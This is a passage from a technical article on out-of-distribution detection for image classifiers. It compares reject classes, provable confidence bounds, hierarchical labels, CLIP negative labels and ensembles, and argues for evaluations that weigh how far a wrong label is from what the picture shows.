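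Differences in how the two teams trained their networks may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and used a smaller set of outliers, while Hendrycks and colleagues only fine-tuned finished networks for 10 epochs. The choice of test matters too, because a network can stay accurate on clean pictures but become less accurate on unusual ones. When outlier exposure replaces "dog" with an even spread of probabilities, the output becomes more reasonable if the picture shows an aeroplane, but worse if it shows a dog in fog, because "dog" was correct.

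### Adding a class for everything else

If outliers are available for training, the designer could instead give them their own class, usually called a reject class. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav et al., 2019) argues that this can work where training for low confidence fails.

Their argument builds on the theorem by Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks. Far from the training data, the class whose logit grows fastest gets nearly all the probability, so confidence stays low only if at least two classes tie for the highest growth rate. Nothing in the training enforces such a tie in every direction, whereas a reject class only needs to have the highest rate.

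For example, suppose the dog logit grows by 0.3 per unit of distance, the cat logit stays at zero and the reject logit grows by 0.5. At 30 units, the logits are 9, 0 and 15, so the reject class gets a probability of 99.8%. A network with only the dog and cat classes would give "dog" a probability of 99.99%.

Vernekar and colleagues tested this with points on a plane. The two classes were round clusters centred 20 units apart, and the training outliers lay close around them. The network trained to give low confidence on these outliers still gave high-confidence predictions for many points farther out, while the network with a reject class rejected them. Both approaches worked when the training outliers covered the whole test area.

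Vernekar and colleagues cannot guarantee that training will give the reject class the highest rate everywhere. They also acknowledge that the argument, like the theorem, does not apply directly to images. It concerns outliers near the edge of the training data, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used a broad collection. For broad outliers, Vernekar and colleagues see no theoretical reason to prefer either method, but note that the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues favour training for low confidence.

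On real pictures, a reject class seems to work mainly for things that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" class, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice. They conclude that the examples must be representative of the OOD pictures the system will receive, which is unrealistic for uses such as self-driving cars, where each unexpected input is different.

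The failures in this test may be less absurd than they seem from the detection figures. Hamsters and mice are closer in meaning to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. If the network labelled a hamster "porcupine", the reject class failed, but the answer is reasonable wherever near labels are acceptable. An aeroplane would be a harder test because it is a large man-made object, like a skyscraper, but also a machine, unlike either of the things in the reject class.

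### Low confidence with a guarantee

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the final calculation so that confidence must fall far from the training data. Their system includes two models of how common a picture is, $p_{in}(x)$ for ID pictures and $p_{out}(x)$ for outliers. It combines them with the softmax probability $p_y(x)$ of class $y$:

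$$\hat{p}_y(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,p_y(x) + \lambda\,p_{out}(x)/K}{p_{in}(x) + \lambda\,p_{out}(x)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of outliers to ID pictures, which they set to 1. The output is a weighted average of the softmax probability and an even spread. For a cat-dog classifier that gives "dog" 97%:

| How common such pictures are | Final probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| 100 times as common among ID pictures | 96.5% |
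| Equally common in both | 73.5% |
| 100 times as common among outliers | 50.5% |

"Dog" remains the top label in every row, so this step cannot make a correct answer wrong. It also doesn't help a program that stores only the top label.

The guarantee comes from the shape of the two models. Each is a sum of bell curves centred at 100 points, and every curve for outliers must be wider than every curve for ID pictures. Narrower curves fall off much faster, so the outlier model has a much higher value than the ID model far from the training data. In one dimension, for example, a curve of width 2 is more than 300,000 times as high as a curve of width 1 at a distance of 6 from their shared centre. Meinke and Hein prove that for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a distance, which they can calculate, beyond which no class gets a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With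 ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 11%.

They also derive a limit for a whole neighbourhood around a given picture. To test whether other methods stay unsure in such neighbourhoods, they started from random noise and searched nearby for the picture that received the highest confidence. Every other method they tried failed on at least one dataset, although random noise should be easy to recognise.

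The guarantee works better for noise than for photographs of aeroplanes because it depends on a distance computed from pixel values. A photograph of an aeroplane may not be far enough from photographs of dogs for the limit to apply. The result then depends on how well a hundred bell curves can separate the two kinds of photograph, and on the classifier, which Meinke and Hein also train to spread its probability evenly across classes on outliers.

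The formula does address one complaint by Li and colleagues, who want detectors to estimate the probability that a picture comes from a different distribution. The weight on the even spread, $\lambda p_{out}/(p_{in} + \lambda p_{out})$, is such an estimate. It is based on the outliers used in training, a collection of tiny web images, so it holds only as far as these represent what the system will receive.

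### Backing off to a broader label

A low-confidence label such as "dog" is not very informative, and neither is an abstention. If the classes form a hierarchy, the system can return a broader label when it has low confidence in a specific one. It adds up the probabilities of all the classes under each label and returns the most specific label whose total passes a threshold.

In this invented example, the classes are husky, malamute, tabby cat and truck, and the threshold is 0.9. "Dog" covers husky and malamute, "animal" also covers tabby cat, and "object" covers all four classes.

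| Picture | Husky | Malamute | Tabby | Truck | Total for "dog" | Total for "animal" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | "husky" |
| Distant sled dog | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 | "dog" |
| Fox | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | "animal" |
| Aeroplane, unsure | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | "object" |
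| Aeroplane, confident | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | "husky" |

The fox is missing from the list, but "animal" is still correct. "Object" is true of almost anything, so it amounts to an abstention. The method cannot correct a confident mistake by adding up probabilities, as the last row shows. It also loses detail, so a user who wanted the breed of the sled dog learns only that it is a dog.

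A subtler problem arises when the hierarchy has a concept "canine" above "dog" but the classifier has no classes for other canines. The two concepts then cover the same classes and always have the same total, so the system never chooses "canine" over "dog", even when the image shows a wolf. It can represent uncertainty about the kind of dog, but not about whether the animal is a dog or some other canine.

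A separate classifier for each level can learn this distinction. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) arranges such classifiers as a series of gates, a design known as nested dichotomies. For a classifier of dog breeds, successive gates could admit only natural photographs, animals, mammals, canines, dogs and known breeds. A scanned digit would fail at the first gate, an aeroplane at the animal gate and a wolf at the dog gate. The method only rejects such pictures, but a designer could show the user the last gate that the picture passed, which for the wolf would be "canine".

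Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues built four gates for MonuMAI, an app that recognises four architectural styles in photographs of monuments. Users have also uploaded sculptures, ordinary buildings and unrelated pictures. The original app rejects a picture only when it finds no architectural elements, such as a pointed arch. The test set had 1,038 monuments in known styles and 5,316 other pictures.

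| | Original app | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted pictures that showed a known style | 41% | 88% |
| Known-style monuments accepted | 90% | 76% |
| Other pictures wrongly accepted | about 25% | about 2% |

The last row can be calculated from the other figures. The gates removed most wrong acceptances, but the app needlessly rejected 24% of the monuments it should recognise, up from 10%.

These losses build up from gate to gate. The gate for natural photographs passed 98% of suitable pictures, the gate for buildings 98%, the gate for monuments 94% and the gate for known styles 81%. Multiplying the four gives 73%, close to the 76% that the whole system kept. The last gate, which uses outlier exposure, has the hardest task because an unfamiliar style can look much like a familiar one. A designer who mainly wants to avoid preposterous answers could loosen that gate and keep the earlier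 ones strict, since a Gothic label is less absurd on a monument in a similar style than on a sculpture.

The comparison somewhat overstates the gates' advantage, because the original app's filter was a by-product of its search for arches and doorways. Comparing them with the energy score or plain outlier exposure would show how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy.

### Giving the system more words

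The best answer for a picture of an aeroplane is "aeroplane". CLIP compares pictures with text, so it can choose from any list of words, and a designer can extend the list without retraining. The extra words, often called negative labels, name things outside the original classes. The system treats a picture as OOD if the negative labels receive most of the probability.

Suppose CLIP gives a photo of an aeroplane a similarity of 0.18 with "cat" and 0.22 with "dog". CLIP typically multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so the gap of 0.04 becomes 4, and "dog" gets 98%. If the designer adds the label "aeroplane", with a similarity of 0.30, "cat" and "dog" together get about 0.03%. The system can now abstain, or return "aeroplane" if the user would find it helpful.

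The extra words can also cause needless abstentions. If a photograph of a dog on a sofa has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.28 to the extra word "sofa", the listed classes get only 27% of the probability, although "dog" is correct. Objects that match none of the extra words also remain a problem, because softmax divides all of the probability among the listed classes and the extra words.

A threshold on the similarity itself avoids this division. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues used one to clean the training pictures for their monument gate. They wrote several descriptions of each concept and kept a picture only if its similarity with at least one of them reached 0.25, a value they tuned on pictures that people had checked. They put the remaining pictures in an unmatched pool. This is a form of abstention, although their results don't separate its errors from those of the gates.

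Adding words to CLIP's list helps only as far as CLIP can distinguish what they describe. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, it sometimes confused real things with look-alikes even when both were on the list.

Multimodal models that take pictures and text can be given the option "none of the above" directly, but they may not choose it when they should. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every blank patch even though "other" was an option. Newer models may use such an option better, but a designer would need to test this with pictures for which it is the only correct answer.

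### Ensembles and larger networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which lowers confidence wherever they disagree. If one network classifies an aeroplane as a dog with 97% confidence and another classifies it as a cat with 97% confidence, the average is 50% for each. If both classify it as a dog with 97% confidence, the average is still 97%.

Li and colleagues argue that this approach measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network the training data support. That uncertainty shrinks with more ID images, even though an OOD image still belongs to none of the classes. They tested the argument on the classes airplane, dog and truck, using a Bayesian last layer, which considers a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of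 an ordinary network.

This is weaker evidence against ensembles of whole networks, because all the plausible versions in the experiment shared the same features and differed only in the last layer. More pictures of cats and dogs determine what a network does with cats and dogs, but two whole networks could agree on all of those and still extract different features from an aeroplane. The experiment does not show how often this happens in practice.

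Larger networks trained on more varied pictures detect OOD inputs better. The table gives the FPR@95 for each collection for two networks that Li and colleagues tested, using softmax confidence as the score.

| OOD pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 56% |
| iNaturalist | 70% | 45% |
| Textures | 66% | 48% |

The improvement is substantial and does not reduce accuracy, but around half of the OOD pictures still go undetected. Part of the benefit of broader training can also come from having already seen the supposedly new objects. Among 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, those first trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, were much better at detecting those pictures but hardly differed in ordinary accuracy.

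## Why does the distinction matter for out-of-distribution detection?

A confidence threshold filters out a classifier's low-confidence mistakes, so the mistakes that pass all have high confidence. Whether one of them is preposterous therefore depends only on how far the label is from what the picture shows.

The usual scores for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors don't distinguish preposterous answers from reasonable ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes FPR@95 as particularly relevant to safety-critical uses, because it measures the risk of accepting OOD pictures. But FPR@95 only measures the share of OOD pictures a detector accepts and, like AUROC, doesn't take into account the labels the classifier gives them.

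### Two detectors that miss 20% of the pictures

Suppose two detectors process the same 100 pictures of unlisted objects. Fifty show objects close in meaning to a listed class, like the wolf, and fifty show objects far from every listed class, like the aeroplane. Each near picture that a detector misses gets a near label, for a penalty of 1, and each far picture it misses gets a far label, for a penalty of 10.

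| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Near pictures missed (of 50) | 18 | 2 |
| Far pictures missed (of 50) | 2 | 18 |
| Share missed | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of near labels | 18 | 2 |
| Cost of far labels | 20 | 180 |
| Total cost | 38 | 182 |

B's mistakes carry almost five times the penalty of A's. A and B could also have the same AUROC, for example if B gave the far pictures A's scores for the near ones, and the near pictures A's scores for the far ones.

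If each abstention carries a penalty of 2, detector A does slightly better than a perfect detector. A and B each catch 80 pictures, which adds 160 to their penalties and brings the totals to 198 for A and 342 for B. A perfect detector would abstain on all 100 pictures, for a total of 200. A's total is lower because a near label carries a smaller penalty than asking a person to look. A designer who picked the detector with the best AUROC would choose the perfect one and get a higher total penalty than with A.

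Real detectors differ in which pictures they miss. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors that measure distances between features catch far pictures easily but often give near ones the same scores as in-distribution (ID) pictures, which is A's pattern. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on collections at different distances from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near collections, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew.

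### Listed objects in collections of unlisted ones

A test of OOD detection needs pictures that show none of the classifier's classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random pictures from each collection that researchers commonly use as OOD for ImageNet-1K, and many of them showed an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

| Collection | Pictures showing a listed object |
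|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (organisms) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy (other ImageNet classes) | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet classes) | 41.6% |
| C-OOD (other ImageNet classes) | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD (other ImageNet classes) | 32.1% |
| 360 classes from an older ImageNet edition | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O (assorted objects) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

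With 400 pictures per collection, chance could shift these figures by up to about five percentage points. Some of the overlap comes from the category names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, and the rest comes from objects that happen to be in the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs in ImageNet-O because they fooled a network, but the figure for ImageNet-O means some of the confident "mistakes" on it may be correct labels.

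Contamination can make a better classifier look worse. One picture of a flying fox, a large bat, had oranges in the background. A vision transformer labelled it "orange" with enough confidence to pass the threshold, while a weaker ResNet-50 labelled it "squirrel monkey" with too little confidence to pass. The test counted the transformer's correct label as a failure and the ResNet-50's wrong one as a success. On Species, a detector that accepted 95% of the pictures with listed objects and rejected all the others would still appear to have a false positive rate of 54%.

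Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It contains 5,879 pictures in 64 categories, and the researchers checked each picture themselves. Since the categories are separate, it is possible to see which objects a detector misses. These are some of the hardest for the detector with the best average, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance:

| Unlisted object | Pictures accepted | Common wrong label |
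|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | carbonara |

All five labels are close in meaning to what the pictures show. A detector that accepts 98% of fur seals fails almost completely by the usual measure, but a user who reads "sea lion" gets a nearly correct answer. In NINCO's average, these acceptances count as much as accepting an aeroplane as "dog" would.

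The researchers also tested simple artificial pictures, such as plain black, white and grey ones, which a camera might produce if something covers the lens. They suggest counting a detector as failing such a test if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures. A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, accepted every black, white and grey picture when it used the Mahalanobis distance, although this combination did well on photographs. This resembles detector B, which catches subtle cases but misses obvious ones.

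With softmax confidence as the score, the same ConvNeXt accepted none of these blank pictures, so its confidence on them must have been lower than on most in-distribution pictures. The other detector failed badly, but the answers would be preposterous only if the system hid the low confidence from the user.

By NINCO's standard, a wolf is OOD for a cat-dog classifier because it does not fit the definition of either class. Accepting it as in-distribution is therefore a mistake, whichever label the classifier gives it. But NINCO would put wolves and aeroplanes in separate categories, so anyone could count the mistakes for each.

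### Similar looks and similar meanings

"Near" can refer to how a picture looks or to what it means. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate the two:

| | Same meaning as a class | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the training pictures | in-distribution | near OOD |
| Looks different | shifted (covariate shift) | far OOD |

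Trained networks generated pictures for the near and shifted groups. Strong detectors, including vision transformers, did worse on these pictures than on the usual collections, but detectors that did better on one also tended to do better on the other.

"Same meaning" is a yes-or-no criterion here. A wolf and an aeroplane both differ in meaning from "dog", so the wolf is near OOD only because it looks like a dog. A hot-air balloon that looks like a volleyball is also near OOD, even though "volleyball" is a useless label for it. A detector that misses only near-OOD images, in this sense, could therefore still let through preposterous answers.

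The generator also needed a way to measure meaning. Mukhoti and colleagues used the disagreement between several classifiers. With $T$ networks, where $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities from network $t$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, the disagreement is

$$M = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t).$$

If one network labels a picture of an aeroplane "dog" with 97% confidence and another labels it "cat" with 97% confidence, $M$ is about 0.56. If both label it "dog" with 97% confidence, $M$ is zero, the same as for a clear photograph of a dog. The researchers discarded generated pictures with a very low $M$ because they probably showed a listed class. This filter would also remove any picture that all the networks confidently mislabelled in the same way, so the benchmark probably contains few of these mistakes, which are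 the ones that matter most here.

Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used meaning to decide what should count as OOD. They gave ImageNet pictures to a scene classifier, which labelled an alp "mountain" and a mountain tent "campsite". Researchers usually treat both pictures as OOD because they come from another dataset, but a user would probably accept both labels. Recalcati and colleagues therefore sorted ImageNet's classes into ID, near OOD and far OOD by how close they are in meaning to the scene classes.

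If the evaluation of a cat-dog classifier treated wolves as close enough to dogs, "dog" would be the right answer for a wolf and abstaining would be a mistake. That would suit a program that sorts holiday photographs, but not biologists who monitor wildlife. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that the context determines which differences a detector should flag, and that a possible new species should lead to a request for expert help.

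### New classes and wrong labels

A detector may also flag a picture for reasons unrelated to the object in it. To reduce this problem, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a collection of 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. The pictures come from ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so differences in style should give a detector little help.

To avoid disputed cases, the researchers removed every class that is a broader or narrower version of a listed one. They also widened the listed classes, arguing that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles might have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat would then arguably be an unusual example of "animal". In the simplified word tree of canines and felines, "dog" would likewise widen to "canine" for a cat-dog classifier, and a wolf would no longer be clearly OOD.

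ImageNet-OOD contains no wolves or other organisms. The researchers removed them because WordNet mixes biological categories with everyday ones such as "herbivore", which makes it hard to tell whether two classes overlap. This makes the dataset a cleaner test of whether detectors notice objects missing from the classifier's label list, but it cannot measure how well they handle unlisted animals.

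Yang and colleagues used the collection to compare failure detection with new-class detection, in which a detector should flag unlisted objects and nothing else. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 13 networks, for some of their scores. ViM combines the logits with a measure of unusual features, and ASH-B removes and rescales some of the network's activity before computing a score.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
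|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Largest cosine similarity | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |

ASH-B beat softmax confidence by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O. But on ImageNet-OOD, no score beat softmax confidence by even one point, and softmax confidence was the best score for failure detection.

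The largest logit was slightly better than softmax confidence at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures. Objects from new classes were ranked almost identically under the two scores. The difference came from objects from known classes that the classifier had mislabelled. These were scored as more familiar under the largest logit, which helps in detecting new classes but hurts in detecting failures.

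Style also strongly affects many of the newer scores. ViM scored a sketch of a listed object as less familiar than a photograph of an unlisted one in about 68% of comparisons, compared with about 54% for softmax confidence. A cat-dog classifier using such a score could abstain on a drawing of a dog and accept a photograph of a wolf.

A wolf accepted as "dog" is an error in both tasks, since any label for an unlisted object is wrong in failure detection. But if the task allows near labels, an evaluator can easily adapt failure detection by counting "dog" as correct for a wolf and wrong for an aeroplane. New-class detection can't be adapted this way, because its scoring doesn't depend on the label.

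### Can a plausible mistake do more harm?

People notice absurd labels but tend to accept plausible ones, so a plausible wrong label can be more dangerous. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024), a collection of mushroom observations from Denmark, gives a clear example. Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the opposite mistake at worst leaves the forager with no mushrooms. A forager will ignore an app that labels a poisonous species "toaster", but may eat the mushroom if the app names an edible species that looks the same.

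This also happens with unlisted species. The experts behind the Danish records keep adding species, and FungiTastic labels a species "unknown" if it is missing from the training data. If the penalty is 10 for a near label and 1 for a far label, detector A's mistakes add up to 182 and detector B's to 38. In general, the gap between the two totals is 16 times the gap between the two penalties, so B is better whenever the penalty for a near label is larger.

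Even with the original penalties, B can be better if a person checks the labels. As an invented example, suppose users catch 95% of far labels and 20% of near ones before they cause harm. The expected penalty then falls from 10 to 0.5 for a far label and from 1 to 0.8 for a near one. The total expected penalty is 15.4 for A's mistakes and 10.6 for B's.

It is uncertain how many of a classifier's mistakes people notice. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) ran an online study with 225 people on how mistakes affect people's impression of a classifier. Three of their invented classifiers were each right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on items that people found easy to classify, one on difficult items, and one on impossible items. People thought a classifier was more accurate when its mistakes were on harder items.

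That study used sentences about buying a laptop or a jacket rather than pictures. An "impossible" sentence, such as one about buying "a new cheap one", fits both products equally well, so it is more like a picture too blurred to recognise than a picture of a wolf. The participants also judged the classifier as a whole, and the study did not test whether they would act on a particular wrong label.

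Studies with pictures give similar but less direct evidence. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an ImageNet experiment by Tsipras and colleagues in which people checked labels for pictures with several objects and judged the classifiers more accurate than the official labels implied. Raters in the study by Beyer and colleagues often could not decide between closely related classes. Some of the labels people accepted in these studies were correct, so accepting a label was not always a mistake. Neither study measured what people would do with a label afterwards.

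The argument depends on a person seeing both the picture and the label. Software that sorts a million photographs or controls a car's brakes will not detect that "dog" is an absurd label for an aeroplane. Absurd mistakes can also do harm after someone has noticed them. According to earlier research that Papenmeier and colleagues summarise, people stop trusting an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it does better than people overall. A forager who has seen the app label a mushroom a toaster may ignore its next warning, even if that warning is correct.

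The mushroom case is another reason not to treat semantic distance as a measure of harm. But it is an equally good reason not to count every missed picture the same, since that also hides the difference between throwing away an edible mushroom and eating a deadly one.

### What an evaluation should report

A single score cannot suit both the photograph sorter and the mushroom app, because they assign different costs to the same mistakes. An evaluation can instead report how often each outcome occurred, and readers can apply their own costs. For a collection of unlisted objects, the total is

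$$C = a\,N_{abstain} + u\,N_{unsure} + n\,N_{near} + f\,N_{far},$$

where the $N$s count abstentions, low-confidence labels, confident near labels and confident far labels, and $a$, $u$, $n$ and $f$ are their costs. The counts mean little without the thresholds and the distance measure behind them. If the danger depends on a particular pair, such as a poisonous mushroom and its edible double, a distance is not enough and the evaluation should list those confusions separately.

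The report should also include needless abstentions on listed objects, measured on a realistic mix of pictures. Ahmed and Courville criticise AUROC because it doesn't change when unlisted objects become rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show unlisted objects, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 5% of the other 9,900. It then flags 575 pictures, of which only 14% show unlisted objects. A person who has to check all 575 may soon stop looking carefully.

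Some recent benchmarks report parts of this distinction. In *A Multi-dimensional Semantic Surprise Framework Based on Low-Entropy Semantic Manifolds*, Peng, Mao and colleagues (2025) have a system sort pictures into ID, near OOD and far OOD, and penalize its mistakes. The penalty is 5 for accepting a near OOD picture as ID and 6 for accepting a far OOD one. With these penalties, detector A's mistakes would total 102 and detector B's 118, a much smaller gap than with penalties of 1 and 10.

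The ranking of the systems in Peng and colleagues' tests changed when mistakes carried different penalties. CSI sorted pictures less well than KNN+, with an average F1 score of 0.35 against 0.40 (higher is better). But CSI's mistakes incurred 44% of the penalty for accepting everything, against 52% for KNN+. The penalties depend only on the three groups, so a wolf would receive the same penalty of 5 whether the classifier called it "dog" or "truck".

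Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report how the share of wrong labels changes as a system abstains more often. They also use CLIP to measure how far each OOD collection is from the training data. House numbers, for example, are at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 and far from TinyImageNet. But this distance applies to a whole collection and does not show whether a particular label was absurd.

FungiCLEF, a yearly competition for recognising Danish mushrooms, includes the practical consequences of mistakes in its scoring. In 2024, the organisers measured the error rate, a penalty for confusing poisonous and edible species, and a combined penalty for the user. Species missing from the training data counted as "unknown". *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives these results for the public test set. The result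 for the paper's own system comes from an evaluation after the competition.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of poison confusions | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 70.8% | 0.070 | 0.362 |
| Chiu and colleagues | 79.0% | 0.165 | 0.375 |
| Second place | 76.1% | 0.168 | 0.408 |
| Organisers' baseline | 50.7% | 0.660 | 1.153 |

The system with the lowest combined cost was about eight percentage points less accurate than the system by Chiu and colleagues. Its combined cost was lower because it confused poisonous and edible species less often or less dangerously. The margin is small, but a forager would have good reason to prefer the less accurate system.

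*Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) describes a different task for 2025, in which participants had to return a ranked list of likely species, many of them rare. Such a list could help only users who read past the first name, where they might find the poisonous lookalike just below the edible species.

These benchmarks cover the severity of mistakes, abstention and how far the pictures are from the training data, but none of their scores combines a classifier's confidence in a label with how far that label is from what the picture shows. FungiTastic, a mushroom dataset, would be a good place to start because it records the full biological classification of almost every observation, from species to kingdom, and whether the species is poisonous. With a classifier's confidence added, an evaluator could count how often it confidently gives an unknown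 species the name of a close relative, how often it gives the name of a distant one, and how often either mistake would present a poisonous species as edible.
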